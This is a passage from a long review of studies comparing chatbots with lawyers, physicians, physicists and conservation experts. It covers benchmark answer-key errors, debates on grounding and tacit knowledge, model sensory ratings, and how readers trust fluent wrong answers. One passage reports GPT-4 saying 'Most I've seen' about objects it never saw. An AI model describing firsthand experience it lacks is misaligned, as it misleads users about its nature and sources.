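A test with 45 questions can't show that the models and the experts are equally good. Gemma 2 9B scored 88.9%, six points below the experts, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored significantly lower, at 86.7%.

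The models did much worse without documents when Iyer and colleagues tested them on a larger set of 1,867 questions that nobody had checked by hand.

| Model | No documents | Two documents found by search | The right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.4% | 83.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 80.1% | 90.4% |

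All ten models scored between 62.6% and 69.8% without documents. Some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options. The experts didn't take a closed-book test, so the study doesn't show how much of their own database they remember. It therefore supports the claim that a 2024 model with a good search program could match specialists at looking things up, but not that the model knew as much about conservation as they did.

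### Physicians and health questions

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it involved 262 physicians across 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians listed things a good reply should do, such as asking about a missing symptom or telling the user to go to hospital. The lists contain about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks each reply against these criteria, and its verdicts match doctors' about as well as doctors' match one another, according to The Decoder.

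OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Those who worked alone scored lowest, but physicians who edited replies from September 2024 models could improve them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians who worked alone. However, GPT-4.1 graded the replies, including its own, and physicians don't normally write long chat messages that cover every point on a checklist.

HealthBench Professional, a harder test, followed in April 2026. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, a document or medical research, and its score adjusts for the length of the reply. This adjustment should reduce the advantage of longer replies. The physicians answered questions in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says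 its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* is the source for the scores.

| Who or what answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

A score of 43.7 means that the physicians' replies earned less than half the available credit, not that they were wrong more than half the time. OpenAI built the test and sells the winning product, which is a reason for caution. However, about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included a high share of the hardest conversations. This probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians'.

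OpenAI's next comparison, reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), used human judges. One group of physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign, failed to ask for information it needed or ignored the kind of health care available locally. Panels can often recognize a chatbot's style, though, so a comparison may not be blind even without names.

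The newest result is from October 2026, when Microsoft published a peer-reviewed study of a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex simulated cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). It also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). General physicians would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, so they are a fairly weak standard for complex cases.

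The evidence on choosing treatments seems mixed. *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, August 2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, but the 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' study found that the best models made safer recommendations than generalist physicians. Overall, the best models now seem to write better answers to medical questions than most doctors do unaided.

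### Physics calculations that take an expert a day

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Most of the problems extend a known result, for example by repeating a black hole calculation in four dimensions instead of five. The researchers estimate that a world expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that other physicists would take much longer. Each agent could write and run programs, and tried every problem once with web search and once without.

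| Model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

When it could use search, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved that problem either. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors, and corrected them, which showed that Astra's answers were right. Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average.

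No physicists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 98%. The experts' original solutions are some evidence of how often people make mistakes, but these experts had a large advantage because many were adapting calculations from their own papers.

These results make it hard to predict a model's errors from what people find difficult. GPT-6 Astra routinely does calculations that take a specialist a day, but it correctly named only 54% of the mushrooms in Quesma's photographs on its first guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on the mushrooms but solved 15 fewer of the physics problems. The legal examples are more direct evidence because people answered the same questions. The lawyers got full marks on the question about brokers, which the AI tools did poorly on, and 18% on the one about nonprofits, which the tools did well on.

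Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts explains part of this. The answer to a physics calculation follows from equations, so a model can work it out and run a program to check it, but nobody can calculate where a collector found a beetle. Memory also mattered in physics. Many problems depend on formulas from particular papers, and the models did almost as well without search, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the literature. Theoretical physicists post most of their papers online, so models would probably do worse in a field whose knowledge is mostly in museum drawers or paper files.

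### When the answer key is wrong

The physicists' mistakes are a reminder that a low score can result from faults in the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists, mostly at Yale, checked questions from six physics tests. On four of the tests, they reviewed all 250 questions for which graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol in a preliminary run.

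| Source of the apparent error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Grader rejected a right answer | 95 |
| Model was wrong | 12 |

In one case the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, and the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. Other questions left out a convention that changes the answer.

A strong model usually answers sound questions correctly, so the questions it repeatedly fails are the ones most likely to be faulty. The test therefore can't be assumed to be at fault for 95% of a model's apparent errors in every case. The specialists also didn't recheck questions where the model's answer matched the answer key in that run, so they would have missed any mistake the two shared.

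On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the specialists removed 86 of the 202 questions. It had about 95 right answers out of 202 before the change and about 91 out of 116 after it, so nearly all of the improvement came from shortening the test. The corrected score is reasonable if the 86 questions were faulty, but it depends heavily on the specialists' judgment. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the same exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

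Experts also make mistakes when they judge claims instead of solving problems. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on topics in which they had published. The claims they checked included hidden tests with known answers, most of which contained planted errors such as a misattributed citation. The specialists judged 60.8% of these test claims correctly at first, and 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence that AI agents presented. They knew about the hidden tests and needed to pass them for full pay, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low first score.

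An answer key written by one expert in one sitting could therefore contain many mistakes. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and a model that scores 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Bad questions distort comparisons between models and people less, because they usually lower both scores. For example, Vals AI dropped one legal question that named the wrong jurisdiction, although the lawyers and three of the four AI tools had noticed the mistake and answered under the correct law.

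### Do experts and models make different mistakes?

These studies support only parts of the claim that experts leave things out, run short of time or admit they aren't sure, while models give specific details that are wrong.

There is fairly good evidence that human experts leave things out. The lawyers in the Vals AI test lost marks for incomplete answers, and the physicians in OpenAI's June comparison missed more warning signs than GPT-5.5 Instant. Government lawyers had also overlooked at least 135 state laws in the unemployment insurance survey described earlier. The studies of medical advice and clinical notes found that models leave things out too. Omissions are common in both, but they may be harder to notice in current models' answers because those answers tend to be long.

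These tests provide almost no evidence about the effects of time pressure, which experts surely face in a busy clinic or office. The physicians had as long as they liked, and the lawyers had two weeks.

The studies also don't report how often the experts said they were unsure. In the legal test, the AI tools Alexi, Midpage and ChatGPT reported a total of 18 times that they couldn't find the documents they needed. When asked for the current limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website, while the lawyers found the figures and got full marks.

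The claim about specific wrong details has better support, at least for models. Many of their physics errors were substitutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used published formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four. Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper, although the question gave different ones. GPT-5.6 Sol copied a minus sign from a paper about a similar quantity, where the sign was correct. In another problem, it found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. Each of these answers would look competent to anyone who didn't redo the calculation.

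Experts may make the same kind of mistake. Chandra and colleagues describe the errors in the physicists' solutions only as subtle, and a physicist who adapts an old calculation could easily forget to change a formula. None of these studies classified every error by models and experts on the same questions using the same categories, which a proper comparison would require. At most, they show that the lawyers' answers were completely wrong less often than the AI tools' answers and incomplete more often.

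### What written tests favour

All of these tests use written questions in which someone has already selected the facts, as in a medical exam paper. A doctor has to get the facts from a patient who may be frightened or forgetful, and a mycologist has to dig up the base of the mushroom. None of these studies involved a patient or specimen, so they can't measure skills that need practice.

Every question also needed an answer that a marker could check. In law, this excludes many of the questions that clients pay for, such as whether to settle a case. Vals AI told each participant which jurisdiction's law to search and allowed no follow-up questions. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a well-defined calculation comes late in the work, after the physicist has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, agents are poor at making these choices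 and at switching to a related problem when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents hadn't fully solved any of them.

Some choices favoured the experts instead. The conservation team had built the database it was searching, and the physicists could choose problems they had already solved. Most of the models tested are also older than the best ones available now.

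The ban on AI makes the human scores somewhat artificial too. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder, 72% of US doctors said they used AI in their clinical work. For their patients, the more useful comparison is between a doctor with a chatbot and a chatbot alone. The early HealthBench results suggest that the outcome of this comparison changes quickly, since physicians could improve on a model's replies in September 2024 but might not be able to do so with a much stronger model.

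## Whether lack of firsthand experience causes the errors

Chatbots may make some of their errors because they have no firsthand experience, such as picking mushrooms or examining patients. A naturalist who reads that marsh tits dig their own nest holes can compare the claim with memories of watching the birds, while a model trained only on text can compare it only with other text.

This explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence: that models don't understand the words they produce, that they lack facts practitioners know but nobody has written down, and that they can't notice their own mistakes. A model could understand every word of a field guide and still not know how firmly to press a mushroom to see whether it bruises. It could also learn everything about two similar birds and still not notice when it swaps them.

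### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case that language models don't understand words. They define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however much text it is given, because the text contains only the words and not what they are linked to.

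In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise like B's. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

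The bear example no longer fits current chatbots, which give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot's training text includes survival manuals. Bender and Koller anticipated part of this objection and replied that people always find new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many answers. But memorized answers can't explain how GPT-6 Astra solved unpublished physics problems.

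That result doesn't refute Bender and Koller's central argument, because it covers only models trained purely on text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with words, or from computer programs paired with tests of what the programs should do. Developers now train most leading chatbots on images as well as text, so the argument applies to them only in part.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists call the link between words and the world *grounding*. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article, argues that models have no sensory grounding, and suggests that their answers are coherent anyway because language itself is so constrained. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that whether grounding matters is partly an empirical question. If a text-only model's concepts turned out to be indistinguishable from a grounded model's, there would be little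 reason to think grounding mattered for the purpose at hand.

This debate matters less for factual errors than it seems to. Chatbots are much more accurate about robins than about mites. A general failure to understand words can't explain that difference, because it would apply equally to both subjects.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists can't state the rule they follow to keep their balance, and someone who memorized the rule still couldn't ride. Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. A birdwatcher uses it to recognize a distant bird from the way it moves, and a nurse uses it to see that a patient is getting worse before any measurement changes.

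The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans built a scale of expertise partly on this idea in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) list its levels. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Someone at a higher level has read a field's own papers but may not know which ones people in the field consider important. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to talk like a practitioner without being able to do the work, and *contributory expertise* is the ability to do it.

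Collins tested his own interactional expertise. After he had studied gravitational-wave physicists for years, he and one of the physicists answered a set of questions about their field. Nine other specialists compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist. A reviewer in American Scientist objects that the scale counts ordinary abilities, such as speaking a first language, as expertise. That's a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the distinction between talking about a field and working in it.

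Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual can learn the language without sharing their physical abilities. If so, someone who has never built a detector could still describe one accurately, and perhaps a model could too. So even if chatbots have interactional expertise at best, Collins's theory doesn't support the conclusion that they make mistakes because they can't do the work.

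His more recent criticism of language models concerns conversation. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied mainly on tacit knowledge built up by talking in small groups of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that models can't, or at least currently don't, have access to such talk. This is a plausible reason for a chatbot to take a bad paper seriously. But a missing record of what the physicists said to one another is closer to missing text than to missing experience.

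The tests described in earlier sections could hardly have detected a lack of tacit knowledge, because most of them checked answers against written sources. For example, when GPT-4.1 named the wrong countries for where a frog lives, the right ones were in the Red List. The NOHARM study is a partial exception, since its physicians used their own judgment to rate possible actions. A lack of tacit knowledge also seems more likely to cause omissions than false statements. A chatbot whose training text didn't describe how a rotten stem feels will probably not mention it unless the user asks.

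### Learning from other people's reports

Experts get most of their knowledge from other people too. Suppose a drug lowers the five-year risk of a stroke from 4% to 3%. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 patients should expect six strokes instead of eight, a difference too small to notice, so the doctor has to trust published trials. Few entomologists have visited most of the places on their specimen labels. Court decisions are texts, so lawyers learn their holdings by reading.

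One common view in the philosophy of *testimony*, or learning from what others say, is that speakers can pass on only what they know themselves. Jennifer Lackey argues against this in *Learning from Words* (2008) with the example of a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks that is her duty. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved, even though she doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on what the speaker believes.

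If Lackey is right, a chatbot could pass on knowledge about beetles without understanding or believing anything about them. Her argument doesn't show that chatbots do this, because it requires their statements to be reliable. The teacher's lessons are accurate because she prepares them from good sources. A chatbot has no such source when it answers from its parameters about a beetle that its training data barely covered.

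### What people born blind know about animals

Studies of people blind from birth show how much a person can learn about appearance without seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. They asked the participants to sort the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by color. The sighted participants also described their piles, and the researchers measured how brief and consistent those descriptions were.

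| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (1 = perfect) | Ease of description (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on color, which sighted participants found easiest to put into words. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but blind participants made no such groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn mainly by remembering descriptions, since they should then have done best on color.

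Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same kind of inference helped them with sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. Among blind participants, 55% correctly said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

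Some chatbot errors resemble the mistake of thinking that hippos have fur. A person who has never seen a hippo can infer that it has four legs but not that its skin is bare, and a model can infer an oak's family from its genus but not the countries where it grows. Such inferences fail when the species is an exception to its group, or when the feature doesn't depend on the group.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, offer a different explanation for the result on color, which is that blind people may have learned the colors they heard people mention. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colors used with the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most common color was not the typical one. For example, people say "white elephant" but seldom say that an elephant is gray.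 Only a quarter of all the color descriptions gave the animal's typical color.

This shows how easily a lack of text can be mistaken for a lack of experience, since people often don't state facts that everyone can see. However, subtitles are a poor sample of a language model's training text, which also includes encyclopedias and children's books that describe elephants as gray.

Later studies also find the largest gaps for animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted participants. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments agreed least for birds, and leaves open whether blind and sighted ornithologists would agree more. Blind people can know a visual fact without using it.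 *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored color when sorting them.

These studies show that people can learn a lot about appearance without vision. But someone who has never seen a cat has usually stroked one, so the studies don't show that people could learn this without any senses, which would be closer to a language model's situation.

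In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. Individual blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. All three gave more colors to objects that benefit from them, such as a book of fairy tales, than to objects like an instruction manual. When asked to explain its answer about manuals, GPT-4 began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had not seen any in the sense a reader would assume.

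### Sensory ratings from language models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models and people on sensory concepts. The researchers had 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated in existing surveys. When asked how strongly they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly human beings experience them.

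The table counts the comparisons in which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Type of rating | Example | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is a flower? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience a flower by smell? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
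| Motor | How much do people experience a flower through movements of the torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models' answers differed most from people's on movement. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4 overall and also had trouble with sensory and motor features. This is the best evidence that models lack something bodily experience supplies. But the study measures how differently models and people weigh the senses, not how often models get facts wrong. A model that rates a flower's smell too low might still describe the scent of a particular rose correctly.

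Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, found closer matches with a different task. They gave GPT models written descriptions of two stimuli and asked how similar the stimuli were. For colors, the descriptions were codes such as #FF0000 for red. Each question included three examples with ratings from people.

| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people | Agreement among people |
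|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Colors | GPT-4 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Tastes | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | Not given |
| Instrument sounds | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | Not given |

GPT-4 even rated notes an octave apart as sounding alike. People agreed with one another about consonants even less than the models agreed with them, so the models' low agreement there doesn't show that they were poor at consonants. The low figures for tastes and instruments are hard to interpret without knowing how much people agreed with one another about those.

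A model can work out much of the answer to a question about pitch or color because color codes are sets of numbers and music textbooks explain octaves as ratios of frequencies. Nothing comparable exists for texture or for smells such as a mushroom's. The high scores on pitch and color therefore show that text contains a great deal of information about some senses, but not that it contains as much about others.

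Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar across all the ratings together. The correlation on English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no senses. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model hadn't simply memorized numbers for English words.

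This result is weaker evidence than it appears for the view that only text is missing. The ratings came from people who can smell and touch, so training on them gave the model a numerical summary of those people's experience. Some of the gain may also come from learning how people use a rating scale, since training on sensory questions in another format helped much less. Taste and smell improved least. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ratings for those senses, most of which were close to zero and gave the model little to learn from.

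*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor features, emotions and inner states, social features, and word associations. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

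When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings instead, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models apparently have much of the information but, when they write freely, don't use it as people do, like the blind participants who knew the colors of fruit but didn't sort by them. If this also holds for descriptions of animals or diseases, chatbots would leave out details such as the smell of a fungus, but that is only a guess because the experiment covered abstract words.

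### What training on images changed

If missing experience causes errors, training a model on images should help most with visual features. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4, which they describe as trained on images. It improved on GPT-3.5 most for ratings closely related to vision, and closeness to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts.

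Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead over the average of the older models was no larger on colors (0.15) than on pitch or taste (both 0.16), which pictures can't teach. They credit better training on text. Newer results also cast doubt on the idea that more senses automatically make a model more like people. Chlapanis and colleagues found that training on several kinds of input didn't close the gap for abstract words. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came closer to people's ratings than GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on sound as well as images and text.

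None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues call their 2023 version text-only, while Xu and colleagues used a version from about the same time as an example of a model trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4's answers about colorful objects don't show what a model can learn from language alone. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without.

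### Noticing a mistake

Models can sometimes notice their own mistakes. They are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues reported, and comparing an answer with retrieved documents or with another model's answer catches many errors. The claim that models can't notice their mistakes still has some support. *More problems of large language models* (2026) attributes 13 kinds of failure mainly to models' sources of information, and its first group is "failures of reflexivity", roughly failures to reflect on their own answers.

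Memory of real specimens is a powerful check on errors, but only about things a person has encountered. A mycologist who has smelled hundreds of mushrooms would catch a wrong smell, but not a wrong year of publication. Experts also miss errors in their own written work, as the physicists did in the solutions they corrected because of GPT-6 Astra's answers. A model with access to a specimen may not use it. Some models in Quesma's test were given a photograph of a mushroom and still described gills that matched the wrong species.

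Firsthand experience should help most when the written sources share a mistake. If fifty websites copied the false claim that marsh tits dig their own nest holes, a chatbot that searched for confirmation would find it repeated, but someone who had watched the nests would know it was wrong. The popular myths about herbs that chatbots repeat are probably errors of this kind. A controlled trial or a good reference database can also correct them, so the check must be independent of the copied text but need not be the user's or the model's own experience.

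### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about facts that appear equally often in the training text. A third explanation should be considered alongside the two obvious ones, because models can infer some facts from similar cases.

| Explanation | Effect of rarity | Smell, texture and handling, compared with equally rare dates and names |
|---|---|---|
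| Missing experience | Need not matter | Worse |
| Missing text | Large | About the same |
| Missing text, partly made up for by inference | Large for facts that a model can't infer | Often better |

Models are less accurate on subjects that rarely appear in their training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell when they retrained it without certain documents. Neither version had any firsthand experience, so experience can't explain the difference. GPT-4o also did much better on conservation questions when it received the right document, although it still had no firsthand experience of conservation work.

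Chatbots also make many errors on subjects where firsthand experience is irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 got many of Dahl and colleagues' questions about court cases wrong. Given these results, missing text is enough to explain many of the errors that researchers have measured. Missing experience could still cause additional errors about sensory facts, which few of those tests included.

Missing text can't be the whole explanation either, because the type of fact also matters. Uryu's models were much better at classifying species than at naming the countries where they live, and neither task involves smell or touch. Inference explains part of this gap. It could also make a chatbot more accurate about an obscure beetle's anatomy than about its date of discovery, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lack of firsthand experience caused the errors.

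Xu and colleagues' results, which rely on ratings of common words, can't show whether the errors come from a lack of experience or from gaps in written text. The results seem to support lack of experience, because more than 95% of the words tested were familiar to nearly everyone, so rare words can't explain why the models did worse on the senses. But people may rarely state the properties of a common word, as in Ostarek and colleagues' example of gray elephants. Xu and colleagues give both explanations as possible reasons for the poor results on movement: people seldom describe movements in writing, or learning about movement requires a body.

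Mushrooms would be a good subject for a direct test, because field guides record their smell and texture as well as who named them and when. Researchers could choose facts of both kinds that appear in the same number of training documents, counting only documents that state the fact, not all those that mention the species. They would also need to use smells that several guides agree on, since people describe smells inconsistently.

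The scoring would have to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose a third of the mushrooms in the test smell of flour, while only 3% were named in the most common year. Always giving the most common answer would score 33% on smells and 3% on years. A model that got 50% of the smells and 40% of the years right would be worse at smells despite the higher raw score, because it got about a quarter of the way from the baseline to a perfect score on smells and 38% of the way on years. If gaps like this persisted across many species and models, missing experience would become a much more credible cause, especially if training on more written descriptions of smells didn't close them.

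## How people judge and use fluent wrong answers

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Several experiments have measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Court decisions and reports of poisonings show some of the consequences when they can't.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models from 2023 and 2024. Each participant saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

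They scored both kinds of confidence with Yona and colleagues' measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the scores for the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
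| GPT-4o-mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations didn't reflect it. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half of them right. Ordinary users see fewer errors, so the same trust would be less misplaced.

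In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 at telling them apart with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance.

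When the researchers simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, participants became better at telling which answers to trust. This is encouraging for the "faithful uncertainty" that Yona and colleagues propose. But the wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

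### Medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers sorted those answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

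| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

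The label "low accuracy" may overstate how bad the answers were, though. An answer fell into that group if three physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth rated it "yes", so some may have contained nothing false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written these answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, rated the doctors' and the AI's answers about equally accurate. The study is good evidence that readers didn't share the first physicians' doubts, but weaker evidence that they would accept dangerous advice.

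Patients also have to describe their symptoms to a chatbot and decide what to do with its reply. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

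| | Relevant condition named | Right kind of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left out details the model needed, and they didn't always follow its correct suggestions. These failures were the main problem here, rather than trust in wrong answers. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix them, but better questions from the model might.

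### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people only stop trusting a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong if someone tells them the right answers.

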